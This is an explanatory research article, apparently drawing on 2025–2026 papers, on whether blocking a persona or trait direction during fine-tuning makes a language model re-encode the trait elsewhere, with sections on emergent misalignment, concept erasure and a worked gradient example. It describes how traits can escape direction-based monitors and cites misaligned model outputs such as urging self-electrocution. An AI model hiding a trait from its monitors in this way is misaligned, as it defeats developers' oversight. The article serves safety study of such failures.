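# Does blocking a trait direction during training move the trait to other representations?

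## What does it mean to block a trait direction, and what would count as relocation?

Blocking a trait direction is a way of fine-tuning a language model on data that may teach it an unwanted trait, such as malice or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Developers first find a direction in the model's internal numbers that tracks the trait. They then interfere with that direction during training, hoping the model will learn the task in the data but not the trait. This can fail in two ways. The model may learn the trait in a way that is still visible along the blocked direction. In relocation, the model also learns the trait, but something other than the blocked direction carries it, so a developer who monitored only that direction would miss it.

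### Activations, the residual stream and training

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*, the vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, which works on one token's vector at a time. A layer adds its result to the vector it received:

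$$r^{i} = r^{i-1} + f_i(r^{i-1})$$

Here $r^i$ is the vector after layer $i$ and $f_i$ is that layer's computation. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector at a given layer for a given token.

What one layer writes into the stream stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the open model that Nadaf (2026) studied in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, has 48 layers, and each activation has 5,120 numbers. Blocking one direction at one layer leaves 5,119 other independent directions available in just that layer.

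Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that define each layer's computation. A loss function measures how badly the model predicts the training text, and gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, specialised dataset. It often trains only small add-on matrices, called LoRA adapters, and leaves the original weights unchanged.

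The training procedure doesn't specify which internal features the model should use. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) infers that if two features lower the loss equally well, nothing in training favors one over the other. This makes it plausible that blocking one direction would move the trait to another representation.

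### Persona vectors and trait readings

A trait direction is a direction in activation space along which activations differ when the model shows a trait. A much-used recipe for finding one comes from Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe how they apply it to malice. They put the same questions to the model twice, once with instructions to be an evil assistant and once with instructions to be a helpful one. A second language model, acting as judge, scores the answers for malice from 0 to 100, and a pair stays in the set only if the evil answer scores at least 50 and the helpful one below 50. They then average the activations over each set of answers and subtract:

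$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}$$

The result is one persona vector per layer. To get a trait reading for an activation $h$, one takes its component along the vector:

$$c(h) = \langle h, \hat{v} \rangle, \qquad \hat{v} = v / \lVert v \rVert$$

Geometrically, this drops a perpendicular from the activation onto the line through $v$ and notes where it lands.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked such readings during training in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They computed directions for seven traits, including sycophancy and power-seeking, on the model before fine-tuning. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the current model, averaged the activations at the last prompt token, and recorded how far the reading on each direction had moved from its starting value. Because the directions stayed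 fixed, the readings are comparable from step to step, but they can become less accurate measures of the traits as the model changes.

### Emergent misalignment

Several experiments on blocking use emergent misalignment as the trait to prevent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then told users to electrocute themselves and advocated human eradication in reply to prompts unrelated to programming.

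Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Domingues and colleagues narrow this definition by requiring both the prompt and the bad content to lie outside the training domain, so a model trained on bad medical advice does not qualify by giving more of it. They also require a real change in behaviour rather than a loss of competence, and they distinguish emergent misalignment from weakened refusal, where fine-tuning merely makes a model more willing to go along with harmful requests. Nadaf describes a control for the original finding: when the vulnerable training code is presented as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappears.

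Experimenters usually measure misalignment with a judge model that rates each answer for alignment and coherence on scales of 0 to 100. In Nadaf's version, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence.

Researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects. One account holds that fine-tuning strengthens a "misaligned persona" that is already latent in the model and represented by a few directions in activation space. Others point to the intent implied by the data, or to properties of the training process. Domingues and colleagues note that each account rests on a different mix of models, data and training set-ups, so nobody can yet test one against another. Only the persona account makes blocking look promising, because it implies that there are only a few directions to block.

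### Five kinds of block

A block is any intervention during training meant to stop a model from learning a trait through a chosen direction or set of features. Blocking methods differ a lot in what they constrain.

*Adding the vector.* Preventative steering adds the persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \varepsilon v$$

Grant and colleagues found that adding the vector during training reduces the trait, even though the vector itself pushes the model toward it. The size of the reduction varies widely with the trait and the strength $\varepsilon$. The usual rationale is that if the added vector already supplies the malice, the weights have less malice to learn. Only the added vector is fixed. Every trainable weight can still change, including those that write along $v$, so the model's own reading can go up or down. Inoculation prompting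 is the verbal counterpart. It adds a prompt that requests the trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

*Projecting the direction out.* Projection deletes the component along the direction before later layers receive the activation:

$$h' = h - \langle h, \hat{v} \rangle \hat{v}$$

For several directions at once, the rule becomes $h' = (I - AA^\top)h$, where the columns of $A$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions. The component along the blocked directions is exactly zero at that point in the network, whatever the weights are. But earlier layers can write the same information in any other direction, later layers can learn to read it there, and layers past the projection can write along the blocked directions again. Concept ablation fine-tuning, from Casademunt and colleagues, belongs to this family, and Fel and colleagues group it with concept erasure.

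*Penalising activation.* A penalty adds a cost to the loss whenever the activation moves the wrong way. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, apply one to sparse-autoencoder latents, the interpretable features into which a trained auxiliary network decomposes activations. For latents that rise with misalignment, the training loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \max\big(0,\; z_k^{\text{current}} - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2\Big]$$

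where $z_k$ is the activation of latent $k$ and "base" means a frozen copy of the original model. A mirror-image term covers latents that fall with misalignment. The penalty is zero until fine-tuning pushes a latent past its original level in the bad direction. It anchors only the listed latents (20 of them, at layer 20, in the main experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), and only softly, since a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it. All other latents are free. So are the layers after the penalised one, which its gradient never reaches.

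Reinforcement learning can also subtract a penalty from the reward, with no gradient flowing through the activation. Training then directly changes which texts the model produces, and only indirectly changes how it represents them.

*Editing the gradient.* During training, the gradient $g = \partial L / \partial h$ says how the loss would change if the activation moved. One can leave the forward computation untouched and edit this signal on its way back to the weights:

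$$g' = g - \langle g, \hat{v} \rangle \hat{v}$$

Grant and colleagues call this neutralising. They also tried forcing the component's sign so that it pushes the reading down or up. Neutralising removes only the direct training pressure along the direction. The activations can still drift along it because they depend on the weights of all the earlier layers, which keep changing for other reasons.

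A variant removes the direction from the weight gradient instead of from the activations. Nadaf compared the two methods using a set of persona directions taken from the model before fine-tuning. Projecting the directions out of the activations throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of judged answers to 0.0%. Removing them from the weight gradient left it at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without a block. The two runs trained different sets of matrices, so the blocking method may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison suggests that knowing a direction was blocked, without knowing how, is not enough to predict much about the effect.

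*Penalising dependence.* The last kind leaves the trait's representation alone and targets its influence on the output. Let $s(h)$ be some score that the model computes from the activation, such as how strongly it favours one answer over another. Fel and colleagues penalise the sensitivity of that score to the direction:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\big[\langle \nabla s(h), \hat{v} \rangle^2\big]$$

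Their example is a model that screens résumés. The model is allowed to represent an applicant's gender, but changing the gender component should not change the score. Under this penalty, the component can be any size as long as the output does not depend on it, and the output may still depend on the same information along another direction. A common variant multiplies the sensitivity by the component, $\langle \nabla s(h), \hat{v} \rangle \langle h, \hat{v} \rangle$. Training can drive that product to zero by shrinking the component instead, which removes the concept from the representation.

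### What can happen to the trait

After blocked training the trait may have ended up in any of several states, and mixtures are possible.

| Outcome | Does the model show the trait? | Where the trait can be found |
|---|---|---|
| Not learned | No | Nowhere: no internal change drives the behaviour |
| Learned less | Yes, more weakly | Along the original direction, at lower strength |
| Re-encoded | Yes | Along a new direction at the same layer, which a newly fitted linear probe can read |
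| Moved to another layer | Yes | Before or after the blocked layer |
| Nonlinear encoding | Yes | At the same layer, but only a nonlinear probe can read it |
| Erased | Not by way of that layer | No probe at that layer can read it |

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to detect a concept in activations. Relocation includes re-encoding the trait, moving it to another layer and encoding it nonlinearly.

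A trait can also be "not learned" because the block stopped the model from learning anything. In Nadaf's projection run, the share of answers showing the narrow behaviour that the data was meant to teach fell from 0.902 to 0.000, and broad misalignment fell with it. The narrow behaviour was itself bad advice, so its loss may be part of the same effect, but a result like this cannot show that the block was selective.

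Saying that a trait was "erased" is a stronger claim than saying it was "not learned", and developers often wouldn't want it to be true. A model can represent malice without being malicious and, as Fel and colleagues point out, it has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it. So a probe that still detects malice after blocked training may be picking up only the model's ordinary knowledge of what malice is, which wouldn't show that the trait had relocated.

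### The test for relocation

A low reading on the original direction is consistent with almost every row of that table. Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the persona vector points along the first. Before the block, malicious answers are at (3, 0) and ordinary ones at (0, 0). If the malicious answers move to (0, 3), the reading on the old vector is zero for every answer, but recomputing the persona vector would reveal the trait. Suppose instead that half the malicious answers are at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), while the ordinary ones are split evenly between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups then average to (0, 0), so the recomputed persona vector is zero. No straight line separates the groups, but the product of the two numbers does, since it is 1 for malicious answers and −1 for ordinary ones. The old reading would also be low in a model that never became malicious.

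Projection sets the reading to zero by construction, and an activation penalty directly trains the model to lower it, so a low reading under either block is not evidence about learning.

High readings need checking against behaviour too. Nghiem and colleagues found two fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B that had drifted about equally far along the main axis of their seven-trait space, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

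A claim of relocation therefore has to establish three things.

1. The behaviour is present. The model, trained under the block, shows the trait in coherent answers to prompts outside the training data.
2. The old direction does not account for it. Its reading is no higher than in a comparable model without the trait or, more convincingly, removing that component while the model answers leaves the behaviour in place. If the old reading is high and removing it cures the model, the block was just too weak.
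3. A new reader or a causal intervention finds the trait elsewhere. Refitting, which means computing the probe or direction again on the current model, is the cheapest way to look. Intervening is better evidence, since a probe shows only that information is present and not that the model uses it. Adding the newly found direction should bring the trait out and removing it should suppress it, while a random direction of the same size should do neither.

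Ustaomeroglu and Qu nearly ran this whole test on their own method. When they trained for longer with the penalty still on, misalignment returned, and they considered three explanations. The latents might have changed meaning, so that the penalty no longer suppressed what it was meant to. Earlier layers might have learned to use other features at the blocked layer. Or later layers might have learned to work around the block.

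To check the first, they verified that the autoencoder still reconstructed the model's activations well, though this is fairly weak evidence. To check the last, they repeated the training with all later layers frozen, which should have prevented any misalignment that depended on training those layers. They also used activation patching, which copies activations from the original model into the misaligned one at a chosen point without changing the weights. If the bad behaviour stops, the signal behind it was passing through that point. Finally, they searched the misaligned model again for latents that could steer its behaviour. Together, the results favoured other features at or before the blocked layer.

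## What does removing a concept linearly leave behind?

Concept erasure is a simpler problem than blocking a direction during training, because the representations being edited are fixed. Given a set of vectors $x$, each with a label $z$ for a concept such as gender or part of speech, the goal is to find an edit $r(x)$ that makes $z$ unrecoverable while keeping the other information. Much of this work is about fairness, but the mathematics is the same when the concept is malice or sycophancy. The main lesson is that even after an edit removes everything a linear probe could use, a nonlinear probe may still recover the concept perfectly.

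### Removing one classifier's direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. For a concept with two values, it works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept. Its decision depends only on a weighted sum $\langle w, x \rangle$, so its weights $w$ form a direction in the space.
2. Project that direction out of every vector. The vectors now lie in the classifier's nullspace, the set of points where $\langle w, x \rangle = 0$, so the classifier can't tell them apart.
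3. Train a fresh classifier on the projected vectors. Any success it has must come from a direction perpendicular to $w$.
4. Repeat until a fresh classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Each round costs one dimension, and all the rounds together amount to a single projection.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word vectors. They took the 7,500 most male-biased and 7,500 most female-biased words, measuring bias by a word's position along the direction between "he" and "she". A linear classifier separated the two groups with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds. They also compared ten rounds of INLP with deleting ten directions chosen by hand, such as "woman" minus "man". Accuracy fell to 54.4% with INLP and to 80.7% with the hand-picked directions.

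The hand-picked set included "she" minus "he", the direction that had defined the labels. So a concept defined by one direction can correlate with many others before anyone trains a model to avoid it. In the relocation test, if a new probe finds a trait along a new direction after blocked training, that direction may have carried the trait all along. Checking the same direction in the original model would help show whether the trait moved there during training.

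After the 35 rounds, a small neural network with one hidden layer could still recover gender from the projected vectors with 85.0% accuracy. A nonlinear support vector machine with a radial kernel did no better than chance on the same vectors, so a failed nonlinear probe is weak evidence that a concept is gone.

### Why equal means are enough

INLP needs so many rounds because each one projects out a classifier's weight vector $w$ instead of $\delta$, the difference between the two class means. Projecting out $w$ removes only the part of $\delta$ that lies along $w$. The two rarely line up, because $w$ also depends on how the points are spread, so part of $\delta$ usually survives each round. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) projects out $\delta$ instead. One projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well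 as INLP's 35 rounds had, and it disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why one projection can be enough. They define linear guardedness in terms of loss: a representation linearly guards a concept if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. (Convex losses include cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers.) This property is equivalent to each of the following:

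- every class has the same mean, $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = z] = \mathbb{E}[X]$ for all $z$;
- the representation and the concept have zero covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z) = 0$.

To see why equal means imply guardedness, take any linear predictor $b + WX$ and let $\mu$ be the mean that the classes share. For each class $z$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(b + WX, z) \mid Z = z\big] \;\ge\; L\big(b + W\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = z],\, z\big) \;=\; L(b + W\mu,\, z)$$

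The inequality is Jensen's (the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average). The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that outputs $b + W\mu$ for every input. So for every linear predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well.

For the converse, consider a logistic probe for a concept coded as 0 or 1, where a share $p$ of the examples are ones. At the best constant guess, the probe's weights are zero and it outputs $p$ for every example. The gradient of its loss with respect to the weights is then

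$$\mathbb{E}[(p - Z)X] = -\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z) = -p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the class means. If they differ, the gradient isn't zero, and a small step against it produces a linear probe that beats the constant guess.

Many edits can equalise the means. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit that moves the vectors least on average (in squared distance). It rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, projects out the directions that covary with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. For a two-valued concept and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, this reduces to

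$$r(x) = x - \delta\, \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}$$

Ordinary projection also shifts each vector along $\delta$, but by the amount $\delta^\top x / \delta^\top \delta$, which ignores correlations between coordinates.

LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions for a concept with k classes. Belrose and colleagues compared it with INLP on BERT, an early language model whose vectors have 768 dimensions, using 18 part-of-speech tags as the concept. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, after which a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

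A persona vector is the difference between two class means, so projecting it out achieves linear guardedness at that layer for the responses used to compute it. On other text the means may differ in another direction, and even on similar text the estimate is noisy. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) show that when the concept's signal is strong, the squared mean difference that LEACE leaves on new data scales with the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. They tested LEACE on image embeddings using AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit and 0.54 to 0.55 on new images.

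### A concept with no direction

Equal means put no limit on what a nonlinear probe can read. For a continuous version of the earlier example with malicious answers at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), let $a$ be a draw from a standard normal distribution, let the concept $s$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of $a$, and let the representation be

$$(x_1, x_2) = (a,\; s a)$$

The points lie on the rising diagonal when $s = +1$ and on the falling one when $s = -1$. Both classes have mean $(0, 0)$, and the coordinates' covariances with the concept are $\mathbb{E}[as] = 0$ and $\mathbb{E}[sa \cdot s] = \mathbb{E}[a] = 0$. The representation is therefore linearly guarded, so a persona vector computed from it would be zero and LEACE would not move any point. The concept is encoded only in how the two coordinates vary together. Their product is $x_1 x_2 = s a^2$, so its sign gives $s$ with probability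 one, failing only when $a = 0$.

A neural network needs very little machinery to read it. The expression

$$|x_1 + x_2| - |x_1 - x_2| = 2 s |a|$$

also has the sign of $s$. Four hidden units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise can compute it, because $|u| = \max(0, u) + \max(0, -u)$. In a language model, the multi-layer perceptron in the next layer could do this and write the answer into the residual stream along an ordinary direction. A concept that no linear probe can find at one layer could then be linearly readable one layer later.

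A linear probe trained in the usual way is at chance here because it makes a constant guess, and no linear function achieves a lower loss. But another linear rule, "guess +1 if $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds some tiny positive number", is close to 75% accurate. It is right about every −1 point, where the sum is exactly zero, and about roughly half of the +1 points. Equal means therefore guarantee that no linear probe beats a constant guess on a convex loss, but a linear probe can still beat it on accuracy.

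### What a later classifier can recover

Developers usually keep using a representation after erasing a concept from it. For example, a developer might remove gender from a representation and then train a sentiment classifier on the result, hoping that the classifier's predictions will carry no information about gender. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) analyses whether this hope is justified for log-linear classifiers, which compute a linear score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities. A representation is log-linearly guarded if no such classifier can extract more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ of information about the concept.

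For a two-valued concept and a two-class task, they proved that the task classifier's predictions also leak less than $\varepsilon$. A two-class classifier checks which side of a threshold a linear score falls on. Anyone inferring the concept from that yes-or-no prediction can only keep it, flip it or ignore it, and each option amounts to applying one linear threshold to the original vector. So if the prediction revealed the concept, a linear probe on the original vector could too.

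The proof assumes that every classifier involved outputs one of two fixed probabilities, depending on which side of the threshold the input falls. This assumption is substantial, since the 75% rule above is a two-class classifier whose answers leak $s$ from a representation with equal class means. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell also prove a version for accuracy. If the two concept values are equally common and no linear classifier beats chance by more than $\varepsilon$, then the differences between the two groups in how often the classifier gives each answer sum to at most $4\varepsilon$.

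The guarantee fails with more classes, because picking the largest of several linear scores is not a linear operation. In the two-coordinate example, a point with $s = +1$ is in the upper-right or lower-left quadrant, and a point with $s = -1$ is in one of the other two. Consider a classifier that has four classes with weight vectors $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and picks the class with the highest score. The chosen class identifies the quadrant, which determines $s$.

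Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell found the same weakness in real data. They removed gender from BERT vectors of short biographies with a linear method, then trained classifiers to make gender recoverable from their predictions, without fixing what each class meant. With four to eight classes, gender could be recovered almost completely. Because the classifiers were trained for this purpose, the result shows what is possible, not what ordinary training would produce. It still weakens a common argument in earlier papers that a language model's final layer can't recover a linearly erased concept because that layer is linear. The model uses that layer to choose among thousands of tokens, which act as classes, so its predictions could also reveal the concept.

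### Leakage within task classes

A concept hidden across a whole dataset can also remain readable within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that gender might be hidden across a set of biographies but still readable among those of nurses. He and colleagues proved that some such leakage is unavoidable when the concept correlates with the task.

Let $W$ be a task label with values 0 and 1, and let $q$ be the share of examples with $W = 1$. Within task class $w$, let $m_w$ be the mean vector, $\rho_w$ the share of examples that have the concept, and $c_w$ the covariance between vector and concept. The overall covariance splits into

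$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(m_1 - m_0)$$

Erasing the concept across the whole dataset sets the left side to zero. If the concept is more common in one task class than in the other, and the task classes still have different means, then the last term isn't zero, so $c_0$ and $c_1$ can't both be zero. Linear information about the concept must therefore remain within at least one task class.

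The remainder can be large. Suppose the task classes are equally common, the concept is present in 90% of one class and 10% of the other, and the class means differ by 1 along some coordinate. The last term is then 0.2 along that coordinate. If both classes contribute equally to cancelling it, examples with the concept must average about 2.2 lower than examples without it *within each class*, which is more than twice the distance between the class means.

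He and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored 0.5 on the fitting data, as the theorem requires. But among images with the same diagnosis, their strongest probe reached an AUROC of 0.771 on new data, and a linear one reached 0.606. The edit also worsened detection of the diagnosis, with a linear probe falling from 0.907 to 0.731 and a nonlinear one falling only from 0.918 to 0.897.

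Belrose and colleagues saw a related effect when they erased gender from BERT's vectors for biographies. A profession classifier's accuracy fell slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women in how often it identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier, a single linear layer, on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

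Blocking a trait could easily run into the same conflict, because the trait often accompanies the task in narrow fine-tuning data. If malicious intent mostly appears with bad medical advice, a linear edit fitted across good and bad advice must either remove linear information about advice quality or leave some linear trace of the intent within one kind of advice.

### Erasing nonlinear information

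The next step is to make the representation $X$ statistically independent of the concept $Z$, so that no probe can recover the concept. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) pursue this in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, using a measure of dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC extends ordinary covariance by testing whether any smooth function of $X$ varies together with any smooth function of $Z$, rather than only $X$ and $Z$ themselves. With a suitable choice of functions, it is zero only if $X$ and $Z$ are independent.

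The Obliviator method alternates between two steps. It first trains a network to lower the HSIC between its output and the unwanted concept, while keeping the output dependent on the original vector and, if labels are available, on the task. It then re-expresses the output so that the task information stands out more. Because the erasure is gradual, one can also plot how much useful information is lost at each stage.

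They erased the concept until the best of several nonlinear probes did no better than chance at predicting it. After the best earlier methods, the probes still scored 8 to 12 percentage points above chance on frozen BERT vectors, and 12 to 14 points above on vectors from a BERT fine-tuned for the task. Some of the earlier methods mapped the vectors into a richer feature space and erased the concept linearly there, which protects only against probes that are linear in that same space.

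Three groups of methods have been tested on a shared benchmark, where the task is to erase gender from BERT's biography vectors while keeping profession, which has 28 possible values. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, built LEOPARD, which looks for a projection that makes the two classes match in their whole distributions, not just their means. They compared it with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that train neural networks to do the erasing. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, trained an autoencoder. Its encoder produces a code that depends on gender as little as possible, and its decoder must rebuild the original vector from that code plus the gender label, so the code has to keep everything except gender.

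| Method | Gender accuracy afterwards | Profession accuracy afterwards | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
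| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Autoencoder, without profession labels | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

Always guessing the more common gender gives about 53.5% accuracy. The rows come from two sets of experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. The large differences suggest that much of the apparent loss in profession accuracy came from the removal methods rather than from any necessary link between gender and profession.

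How much erasure lowers profession accuracy also depends on the model that produced the vectors. Akbari and colleagues found that with profession labels available, complete erasure from the vectors of DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a larger and newer model than BERT, lowered profession accuracy only mildly. They conclude that the loss reflects how a particular model has entangled the two concepts. LEACE and LEOPARD both edit the vectors linearly, but LEACE needs to remove only one dimension to defeat linear probes for gender, while LEOPARD removed 618 of 768 to bring a nonlinear probe close to chance.

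None of this guarantees complete erasure in general. Simai and colleagues prove that their autoencoder erases a concept completely and keeps everything else if reconstruction is perfect, the code is exactly independent of the concept, and the information worth keeping was already independent of the concept. Training meets the first two conditions only approximately, and the third is often false. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated, it is intractable to erase a concept so that no nonlinear probe can recover it while preserving the rest. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form, which no practical probe could detect.

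Even when a representation is truly independent of a concept, combining it with other information can reveal the concept. He and colleagues give the example of two independent fair coin flips, $W$ and $Z$, and a representation that records only whether they differ. The representation alone contains no information about $Z$, but together with $W$ it determines $Z$ exactly. A later layer in a language model could recover $Z$ this way, because attention can bring in $W$ from another token.

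### Readable information and behaviour

All these methods measure what a probe can read from a representation, which does not reliably show what the model does with it. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from BERT one layer at a time and measured how much worse the model became at filling in missing words. Performance fell most when they erased it at layer 11, although previous work had found that linear probes read part of speech best at earlier layers.

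They also erased part of speech at every layer of several larger models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this raised prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relied on linearly readable part-of-speech information. They had to fit the erasures in order, from the first layer to the last. Each erasure changes the activations at every later layer, so erasures fitted separately to the original model might miss part of the concept.

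Fine-tuning creates the same problem for a block computed before training starts, since every weight update can change the activations the block was fitted to. It also adds a pressure that a frozen model doesn't have, because any weight change that lets the trait past the block can lower the loss if the trait helps predict the training text. Belrose and colleagues left open whether gradient descent would get around a linear constraint by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

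## Why would gradient descent rebuild a blocked concept along a new direction?

If a concept helps a model predict its training data, blocking it creates an error correlated with the concept. Gradient descent then changes whichever weights can still reduce that error. If some of them can write the concept along a direction the block doesn't cover, the concept comes back there. Fel and colleagues worked this out in a model small enough to solve by hand. In their account, the new encoding grows because it lowers the loss, so the explanation doesn't require any intent to hide the concept.

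### A two-layer model

The input $x$ contains some wanted features $c$ and one unwanted feature $u$. An encoder $W$ (a matrix) turns the input into an activation, a fixed projection $P$ deletes the blocked directions, and a head $w$ (a vector) turns what is left into a prediction:

$$z = Wx, \qquad h = Pz, \qquad \hat{y} = w^\top h$$

As before, $P = I - AA^\top$, where the columns of $A$ span the blocked directions. Fel and colleagues assume the model has already learned to use $u$ and that $A$ covers the directions along which the encoder writes it. Training then continues with $P$ held fixed.

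Take the squared loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[(\hat{y} - y)^2]$ and write $\delta = \hat{y} - y$ for the error on one example. Since $\hat{y} = w^\top P W x$, a small change $dW$ in the encoder changes the prediction by $w^\top P\, dW\, x$, and it changes the loss by the average of $\delta$ times that amount. The change that lowers the loss fastest, along with the matching one for the head, is

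$$\dot{W} = -(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta x]^\top, \qquad \dot{w} = -PW\,\mathbb{E}[\delta x]$$

where a dot means the rate of change under very small gradient steps. This is their Proposition 1. The column of $W$ that writes $u$ into the activation, $W_u$, therefore changes at the rate

$$\dot{W}_u = -(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta u]$$

Training neither strengthens nor removes the old encoding of $u$ along the blocked directions $A$. Every update to $W$ points along $Pw$, which is perpendicular to those directions because $A^\top P = 0$.

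Meanwhile a new encoding starts to grow along $Pw$, the part of the head that survives the projection. The right-hand side doesn't contain $W_u$, so growth starts at the first step even if the block has completely removed the existing encoding. The rate depends instead on $Pw$ and $\mathbb{E}[\delta u]$, and neither is small. $Pw$ is sizeable because the model uses it to read the wanted features. $\mathbb{E}[\delta u]$ is zero in a well-trained model before the block but jumps to $-\beta$ afterwards, where $\beta$ is the weight that the best prediction puts on $u$ (assuming $u$ is independent of $c$ and has unit variance). The block raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2$, and gradient descent rebuilds the encoding because doing so recovers that loss.

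Making the block more precise doesn't help much. When Fel and colleagues tilted the projection so that some of $u$ leaked through, the model rebuilt the concept from a different starting point but at nearly the same speed.

### A worked example

Let $c$ and $u$ be independent with mean zero and unit variance, and let the target be $y = c + 0.5u$. The encoder starts as the identity matrix, so the first axis of the activation holds $c$ and the second holds $u$. The head starts as $w = (1, 0.5)$, which predicts the target perfectly.

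Now project out the second axis. The head receives $(c, 0)$, the prediction falls to $c$, and the error is $-0.5u$. The average of the error times $c$ is zero, so nothing changes in how the encoder writes $c$. The average of the error times $u$ is $-0.5$, and $Pw = (1, 0)$, so

$$\dot{W}_u = -(1, 0) \times (-0.5) = (0.5,\ 0)$$

The encoder starts writing $u$ onto the first axis at rate 0.5. The head doesn't change at first, because the only input correlated with the error is $u$, and none of it reaches the head yet.

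With a step size of 0.1, and with the head held fixed to keep the arithmetic simple, each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap:

| Step | First axis | Prediction | Error | Second axis after the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $c$ | $c$ | $-0.50u$ | 0 |
| 1 | $c + 0.05u$ | $c + 0.05u$ | $-0.45u$ | 0 |
| 10 | $c + 0.33u$ | $c + 0.33u$ | $-0.17u$ | 0 |
| 30 | $c + 0.48u$ | $c + 0.48u$ | $-0.02u$ | 0 |

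If the head trains as well, the first axis ends up holding $0.946c + 0.473u$, the head multiplies it by 1.057, and the prediction is again exactly $c + 0.5u$.

The model has fully recovered its use of $u$, but a measurement along the old axis is still zero after the projection. Measuring before the projection wouldn't reveal the recovery either, because the encoder still writes $u$ along that axis at full strength, as it did at step 0. Neither measurement changes while the model goes from ignoring $u$ to depending on it.

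### Editing the gradient instead

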